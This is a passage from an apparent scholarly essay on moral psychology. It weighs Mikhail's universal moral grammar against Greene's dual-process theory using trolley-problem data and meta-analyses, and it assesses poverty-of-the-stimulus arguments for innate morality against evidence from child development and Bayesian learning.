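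Greene gave up the definition of personal harm because other cases had refuted it. Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon had replaced the people in the trolley stories with teacups, and participants still thought the footbridge version broke a rule more seriously than the switch version did. Teacups have no bodies to injure, so neither version is personal under that definition. Greene also conceded that no distinction between personal and impersonal harm could explain why people judge Ned and Oscar differently, since both throw switches.

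Mikhail and Greene also disagreed about the slow answers. Mikhail held that people who permit Ian to push the man take longer because they must first overcome their recognition that he is committing a deliberate battery. Greene replied that nothing in Mikhail's theory could overcome that recognition. If the moral grammar forbids the push, then anyone who permits it is making a mistake, and the theory doesn't explain that person's answer any further. The theory would fit people's answers best if everyone condemned Ian, and it treats the 10% who do not as noise.

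This seems to me the best point in the exchange.

Mikhail cannot explain the 48% who permit Ned's act unless he allows some other process to overrule the grammar, which would give him a dual-process theory of his own.

Mikhail also criticized Greene's method. Greene's dilemmas addressed the reader as "you," which may have made them more emotional, and asked whether an act was "appropriate" rather than permissible. Greene pointed out that stories about other people produce much the same difference between judgments of the switch and footbridge cases, so the wording is unlikely to explain it.

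By the time he replied, Greene could also cite an experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno. Participants who had just watched a comedy sketch were about three times as likely to approve of pushing the man, but no more likely to approve of flipping the switch. None of this explains what sets off the alarm, however. Greene admitted that he did not know, and suggested that Mikhail's ideas might help explain it.

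### Double effect without a push

Mikhail's participants approved more of throwing a switch to drop a man from a footbridge than of pushing him off. Greene and, separately, Cushman's group tested versions with a trapdoor, and in both experiments people found dropping the man more acceptable than pushing him.

Mikhail's own figures suggest how much this matters. Approval differs by 27 percentage points between Ian and Victor, who both use the man as a means. It differs by 14 points between Ned and Oscar, who both throw a switch, and this comparison is the cleaner test of double effect. Greene also reported that 73% of people permitted the killing in his own version of Ned's case, and 84% in another case where the victim was a means.

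Greene and his co-authors proposed in 2009 that moral judgments depend on personal force combined with the intention to use the victim. Bago and colleagues later tested this idea across countries. Shoving someone with a pole would involve personal force, but flipping a switch would not.

The fullest evidence comes from *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017), which combined 101 published and unpublished studies covering 24,058 participants. Overall, people judged harm more severely when it was a means than when it was a side effect. Where different participants rated the two kinds of harm on a scale, the average gap was 0.87 standard deviations. It was 0.99 in studies where only the means story involved personal contact, and 0.41 in studies without this difference. Where the same participants rated both kinds of harm, the gap was 0.71 with this difference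 in contact and 0.24 without it.

Other studies asked people for a yes or no answer. In cases without contact, the odds that people would permit a harm were about 2.2 times as high when it was a side effect as when it was a means. For cases with contact, Feltz and May report a figure of 19.48, but this seems to be a mistake. They calculate it from a log odds ratio of 2.97, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. The midpoint of that interval gives odds about 7 times as high, which is still a much larger effect than without contact.

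So the distinction has a modest influence of its own, which often does not show up in individual studies. Zimmerman, one of the commentators in the 2013 symposium, found that 89% of participants permitted the killing both in cases like Ned's and in cases like Oscar's. In an unpublished study, May found 77% for both. Experimenters have also found the effect in stories about property, money and pollution, which partly answers the complaint that the principle is only about violence.

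Feltz and May do not think their data settle how contact affects moral judgments. Contact might only help people notice that the victim is a means, without itself being a reason for their judgment. The doctrine of double effect would then survive, though its defenders have not usually supposed that the distinction between means and side effects is hard to notice. Greene favors the view that people respond to a single pattern, prototypical violence, in which acting, using someone and applying force go together. Or people may differ in how much they care about means. If half cared a great deal and half did not care at all, the average would look much like the one Feltz and May found. Such variation would fit the near-even split over Ned, but not a moral grammar that everyone shares.

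Mikhail's defense in *Any Animal Whatever* is that many famous experiments in moral psychology are about harmful battery, although the experimenters do not say so. Contact is central to battery, so a theory built on a prohibition of battery should predict that contact matters. Feltz and May did not test this explanation, because they coded their studies for contact and not for battery. But the defense has the same difficulty as Victor's case. The train's collision with the man is a battery whether or not anyone pushes him, so contact can matter only if some batteries are worse than others.

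### Rules combined with other processes

Several psychologists think that rules and emotions both contribute to moral judgments. The teacup experiment suggests that people can recognize a broken rule without much feeling. Nichols and Mallon described a case in which killing one person would save billions, and people tended to accept the killing. On their account, a person's final judgment depends on rules, emotional responses and consequences. Greene's reply to Mikhail allows for a similar combination, in which something like a moral grammar detects that Ian is using the man, an emotion makes this count against pushing him, and reasoning about the five lives favors pushing. Such a theory can explain why people hesitate over Ned, and why patients with little emotion are more willing to push. However, it rejects Mikhail's claim that the grammar alone produces the judgment.

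Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman offer a more ambitious combination in *Resource-Rational Contractualism* (2026). They suppose that moral thinking aims at arrangements that everyone affected would accept if they could bargain rationally. Real bargaining takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts, such as following a familiar rule, adding up the harms and benefits, or imagining what the others would agree to. In this theory, people are "resource-rational" because they choose among these shortcuts in a way that makes good use of limited time and thought.

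Mikhail's grammar already gives agreement a small role, since it permits Luke's throw on the ground that the frail man would consent. But Mikhail treats consent as one element in the definition of battery, whereas Levine and her colleagues treat agreement as the reason for having the rule. Their theory has its own difficulty explaining why most people condemn Ian's push. If six people did not know which of them would be standing on the footbridge, each would have a better chance of surviving under a policy of pushing, so rational bargainers might well adopt it. The theory can explain the condemnation only if people rely on a general rule against violence or imagine bargaining with a man who already knows where he is standing.

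## Whether children need an innate moral grammar

Mikhail borrows an argument from Chomsky to explain where people get moral rules such as the prohibition of battery. He thinks children know more about morality than their experience could have taught them, and concludes that part of moral grammar must be innate. Most of his critics agree that small children make fairly sophisticated moral judgments, but they think children can learn to make them.

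### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Young children draw certain moral distinctions, such as the one between deliberate and accidental harm.
2. What they see and hear does not teach them those distinctions directly.
3. General learning abilities, which children also use for nonmoral subjects, could not make up the difference.
4. Therefore something specifically moral is innate.

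Prinz considers this the best form of argument linguists have for innateness, and he thinks it would make a very strong case for moral nativism if anyone could find a good moral example.

Chomsky's best-known example is about how English speakers form questions. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, they move the second "is" to the front. A child might guess that the first "is" moves, which works for simpler sentences but here gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children don't seem to make this mistake, and Chomsky argued that they hear too few sentences of the right kind to learn to avoid it. To make the same argument about morality, a nativist would have to find a rule that children follow and a simpler rule that fits their experience equally well, and then show that children never try the simpler one.

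As Phelan complained, Mikhail's book says little about how children acquire morality. But Mikhail has kept to the argument, describing moral knowledge in *Chomsky and Moral Philosophy* (2016) as a complex competence with "a profound poverty of the stimulus". His reply to the 2013 symposium discussed whether double effect or any other moral principle is innate. In a review of Patricia Churchland's *Braintrust*, posted with the reply, he argued that researchers should work out how the mind processes moral information before relating this to genes, brains and evolution. That order is sensible, but it means that for now the case for innateness depends mostly on studies of children.

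### What young children know

In his 2007 overview, Mikhail cites several findings about preschoolers. Three- and four-year-olds judge two acts with the same result differently if the agents had different purposes. Four- and five-year-olds think an accomplice deserves less punishment than the main offender, and five-year-olds have some grasp of negligence and of making amends.

He also cites evidence that young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began this research in the 1970s by asking children about clear cases of each, such as one child hitting another and a child wearing pajamas to school. In a 1981 study, Judith Smetana showed preschoolers pictures of both kinds of misbehavior and asked how bad each act was and whether it would be all right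 if there were no rule against it. Even the youngest, at about two and a half, tended to rate the moral offenses as more serious. The children also said more often that the moral offenses would be wrong without a rule.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite several studies in which children as young as three took intent into account when experimenters removed confounding factors from the stories. In their own experiment, however, children between four and eight relied more on intent and less on outcome as they got older. The change appeared first in how naughty they thought a character was, and later in how much punishment they thought the character deserved. Mikhail could treat the younger children's answers as performance errors, since a vivid bad outcome is hard to ignore. Cushman and colleagues think the children's moral concepts themselves change. On either view, children have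 several years to learn from the people around them before they judge as adults do.

Infants would make better evidence, because they have had so little time to learn. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that six- and ten-month-olds watched one figure help a climber up a hill and another push it back down, and that nearly all then reached for the helper. But in 2025, 37 laboratories led by Kelsey Lucca published a replication with 567 infants, of whom 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. Even the original result showed only a preference for helpers, which infants could have without judging that anyone had acted wrongly.

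In a 2010 study of trolley problems, Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian also found that most children between three and five approved of hurting one person to save five, but not if this required physical contact with the victim. Sensitivity to contact is different from distinguishing means from side effects, and the children in Mikhail's own trolley research were between eight and twelve. So there is good evidence that very young children take account of intent and distinguish moral from conventional rules, but much weaker evidence that they follow double effect, the principle Mikhail has studied most.

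### What children's experience contains

Dwyer (2008), an ally, states the second premise in *Mind Your Morals*, a review of Hauser's *Moral Minds*. She argues that children become able to make moral judgments whether or not they get much explicit instruction or grow up in a religious culture. Her earlier work, as Prinz presents it, applied the argument to the difference between moral and conventional rules. Parents do not explain this difference, they punish children for breaking both kinds of rule, and they raise children in very different ways. Yet children all over the world seem to understand the difference by about age three.

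Prinz replies that parents do teach the difference between moral and conventional rules by how they react when children break them. He cites research in which parents tended to respond to moral offenses by asserting their power and appealing to other people's rights, and to breaches of convention by reasoning with the child and appealing to social order. Researchers have found this pattern among parents of three-year-olds, and also in Japan and India. Other children also react differently to the two kinds of offense. A boy who wears pajamas to school may face some teasing, but a boy who starts fights will make his classmates angry. A child can pick up the distinction by imitating how other people reason about each kind of rule.

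Prinz's evidence shows that the information is available to children, but not that they learn the distinction from it. Parents may react differently to hitting because everyone, including the child, already sees that hitting is a different sort of offense. Researchers could test this by studying families that punish both kinds of misbehavior alike. If Prinz is right, their children should be slower to learn the distinction. His evidence about still younger children is also weak, since it includes his own observations of four toddlers at a party. The toddlers showed no remorse when they hurt one another, and their parents scolded them angrily.

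The distinction may be less clear than the parties to this dispute assume. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, criticize the research tradition that Turiel founded. They and other colleagues had found that adults were more willing to accept some harmful acts, such as whipping a sailor, when authorities at the time allowed them. If people do not always treat rules against harm as independent of authority, nativists have less to explain.

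Dwyer could also say that no child gets feedback on every kind of wrong. Children learn not to bully from the feedback they get when they do it, but few ever get feedback on embezzlement. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, and that children can apply this rule to new cases. He predicts that they will do worse with rules about sex and hierarchy, which are harder to generalize. Applying the rule against harm may explain why a child would condemn an axe murderer. But that rule forbids Hank's turning the train as well as Ian's pushing the man, so Prinz still has to explain how people come to permit one and forbid the other.

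Hauser and colleagues argue that since most adults cannot state the distinction between means and side effects, nobody could have taught it to them explicitly. That is probably true, but children can also learn without explicit teaching. They pick up the local accent from parents who could not describe its vowels, and they could also pick up a moral distinction from what makes adults angry and what adults excuse.

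Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, raises a similar doubt about the second premise. He compares three models of the innate structure behind moral norms. In the first, some norms are innate, and in the second, children have innate principles and parameters. He prefers the third, in which innate biases only make some norms easier to acquire and pass on than others. For example, if people naturally feel disgust at the thought of sex with those they grew up with, rules against incest will tend to catch on. Sripada doesn't think children need innate principles and parameters, because the norms they learn are fairly simple and adults do a lot to teach them.

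Mikhail replied in a comment called *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, accusing Sripada of assuming that children learn simple commands, such as "share your toys" or "don't hit". Mikhail thinks they acquire something closer to a legal system, with exact concepts of battery, intention and justification that no parent explains to them. If he is right about what children know, Sripada underestimated how hard their task is. But Mikhail's evidence for the more exact concepts comes largely from adults. A child who knows that one shouldn't hurt people and should help those in danger, and who has noticed that adults forgive accidents, already knows a good deal of what Mikhail describes.

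The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with nativists that nearly all children develop a capacity for moral thought, and that this capacity is probably an adaptation. But he finds no version of the poverty of the stimulus argument for morality persuasive, because adults organize the environment in which children learn. They might make children take turns, for instance, or tell them stories in which it is obvious who behaved badly. If every generation arranges such lessons for the next, moral development could be as reliable as Mikhail thinks it is, even without innate moral principles.

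In *Moral Development*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) point out that infants who hit and bite their caregivers typically grow into children who condemn most violence. They describe a "constructivist" tradition whose members, including Turiel, think that children's moral views are neither present from birth nor copied from their parents. So showing that children reach moral conclusions nobody taught them is not enough to establish nativism, since the children may have worked some of those conclusions out themselves.

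In 1974 Singer made a more sweeping claim about upbringing, suggesting that many of our moral judgments come from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. Mikhail answers that such origins are compatible with an innate moral capacity. A girl who grows up in Osaka speaks Japanese because of her upbringing, but she also needs an innate ability to learn a language. Dwyer likewise says that family and culture influence the content of a child's moral judgments without creating the capacity to make them. This is a fair answer to Singer, but it doesn't refute Prinz, who agrees that morality depends on innate capacities and denies only that any of them is a moral faculty.

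### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

The third premise is that general learning abilities cannot get a child from limited experience to the right moral rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols, Shikhar Kumar, Theresa Lopez, Alisabeth Ayars and Hoi-Yee Chan argue that they can. Their account uses Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with some confidence in each hypothesis and becomes more confident in those that made the evidence more likely. They rely on the size principle. If two hypotheses both fit a set of examples, the learner should prefer the one that covers fewer possibilities, because those particular examples would be a bigger coincidence if the wider hypothesis were true.

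Suppose a nursery has one of two rules. The narrow rule forbids children to knock over other people's towers. The wide rule also forbids them to let a tower fall by failing to steady it. In this hypothetical case, there are 10 ways to break the narrow rule. The wide rule covers those 10 and another 30 in which a child merely lets a tower fall.

A girl new to the nursery sees the teacher scold three children who have each knocked over a tower. If each scolding is a random draw from the possible violations, any particular one has a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 40 chance under the wide rule. Each example therefore favors the narrow rule by 4 to 1, and the three together favor it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If she started out undecided, she should now be about 98% confident in the narrow rule (64/65). Even if she had thought the wide rule ten times as likely, she should now be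 about 86% confident in the narrow one (64/74).

Nobody told the girl that letting a tower fall is allowed. She inferred it because nobody was scolded for it, so her experience gave her more evidence than a list of the teacher's instructions would suggest. But her inference depends on how the teacher chooses whom to scold. If the teacher never notices children who fail to steady a tower, the three examples were as likely under one rule as under the other, and they give her no reason to prefer either.

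Nichols and his colleagues found in recorded conversations between adults and young children that when adults scolded children, it was overwhelmingly for things the children had done rather than things they had allowed to happen. In the experiments, adult participants read about people who had broken an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. If everyone in the examples had brought about the forbidden result deliberately, participants tended to infer that merely allowing it did not break the rule. If some had only allowed it, participants inferred a wider rule.

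One example of a deliberate act was enough to make participants favor the narrow rule. A nativist could take this as a sign of an innate bias toward rules about acts. In *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (2017), Ayars and Nichols considered whether people instead expect a new rule to be about acts because most of the rules they have met are. Participants who first learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to think that a new rule also covered allowing than those who first learned three rules against doing something. Experience can therefore change the bias, but this doesn't prove that experience created it. People can also unlearn an innate expectation, and adults have had many years of experience with rules before they take part in an experiment.

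These experiments concern the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Hank and Ian both do something that harms a man, but the same reasoning might extend to them. A rule against intended harm covers fewer acts than a rule against any foreseen harm, so children who see adults condemn only intended harm should come to prefer the narrower rule, which forbids Ian's act but not Hank's. However, adults also scold children for being careless. To find out whether children could learn double effect in this way, researchers would have to count how often adults condemn or excuse harms that a child foresaw but did not intend.

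### Which concepts would have to be innate

The girl in the nursery could compare the two rules only because she already understood the difference between knocking a tower over and letting it fall. Bayesian inference is a way to choose between hypotheses, but the learner must be able to think of them first. Mikhail could say that Nichols's learner starts with much of the moral grammar already in mind.

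This would help Mikhail only if the concepts were moral ones. But even Hauser and colleagues consider only the principles that combine act, cause and intention to be specifically moral, not the concepts themselves, and Nichols thinks children can learn those principles. If the concepts were innate and the principles learned, Mikhail would be wrong that people have an innate moral grammar, though still right that they unconsciously analyze acts into causes and intentions.

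Prinz compares this possibility to a flea circus in which fleas play catch with a tiny ball. The ball is coated in a chemical that fleas instinctively dislike, so each flea that touches it propels it away, and the fleas can play catch without an innate capacity for the game. Prinz thinks that morality similarly uses abilities that evolved for other purposes. When parents punish a child or withdraw their affection, the child comes to feel bad about the misdeed, which is the beginning of guilt. An ability to take other people's perspectives then makes her angry on behalf of victims she has never met.

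Mikhail could reply that the prohibition of battery is itself innate, which would also answer Demont's question about where it comes from. Prinz argues instead that societies everywhere invent rules against harm because every society has to limit violence to survive and because people dislike seeing their friends get hurt. He points out that nearly all cultures also have clothing and marriage, which are probably not innate.

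Some of Mikhail's allies do not claim that rules like double effect are innate. Dwyer says that such principles are too coarse to be built into the mind, and cites Hauser as agreeing. Vincent Carchidi, who uses universal moral grammar to explain the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, writes that the theory does not treat norms as innate. This protects the theory from evidence that norms differ between cultures, but it also makes the poverty of the stimulus argument harder to assess. Linguists can state the rule for forming questions and ask whether a child could have learned it. If neither double effect nor the prohibition of battery is innate, Mikhail's allies have to say which finer principles are.

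A more modest nativism may survive these criticisms. Kelly and Stich describe a model by Sripada and Stich in which innate mechanisms pick up the norms of the surrounding community and motivate people to obey them and punish violators. These mechanisms could explain why children readily understand that some things are forbidden, which the girl in the nursery also has to understand before she can learn either rule. But they would pick up rules about table manners as well as rules about murder, and they contain nothing about battery or double effect.

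### Critical periods and second moralities

Children who hear no language until adolescence never fully master one, and most adults find a second language harder to learn than their first was in childhood. Prinz doubts that morality has a similar critical period, or that learning a second moral system is like learning a second language. Hauser and colleagues replied that nobody had systematically compared how people acquire first and second moral systems. They added that linguists discovered the critical period for language only because they already had a good description of what fluent speakers know.

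Their reply is correct, but it leaves the analogy without evidence on a point where there is plenty of evidence for language. Researchers also can't deprive children of moral training to see what happens. Prinz discusses the nearest thing to such a case, a boy of about twelve called Victor, who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once tested his sense of justice by dragging him toward a dark closet after he had done his lessons well. Victor, who had always submitted to punishments he deserved, fought back and bit him. Itard took this as proof that the boy felt the injustice. But Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, so the boy had received some moral training. Prinz adds that even rats can react violently when they expect a reward and get a punishment.

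Children also acquire language in much the same order and at similar ages. Moral nativists might hope to find a similar timetable in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, on which moral reasoning develops through six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. Prinz objects that people skip stages and go back to earlier ones, that few if any adults reach the last, and that more educated people tend to get further. This objection is weak against Mikhail's view, because Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave for their judgments, and Mikhail expects people to be bad at giving reasons for judgments that come from an unconscious grammar.

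The doubt about second moralities is more of a problem for Hauser than for Mikhail. Hauser thinks that cultures set moral parameters differently, so someone who moves to a new culture as an adult should have trouble resetting them. If moral grammars are as alike as Mikhail believes, a migrant has little new grammar to learn. Researchers could test Hauser's prediction by giving the same moral dilemmas to people who moved between two very different cultures at different ages. If morality has a critical period, those who moved as small children should judge like the locals, while those who moved as adults should keep some of their original intuitions even after decades.
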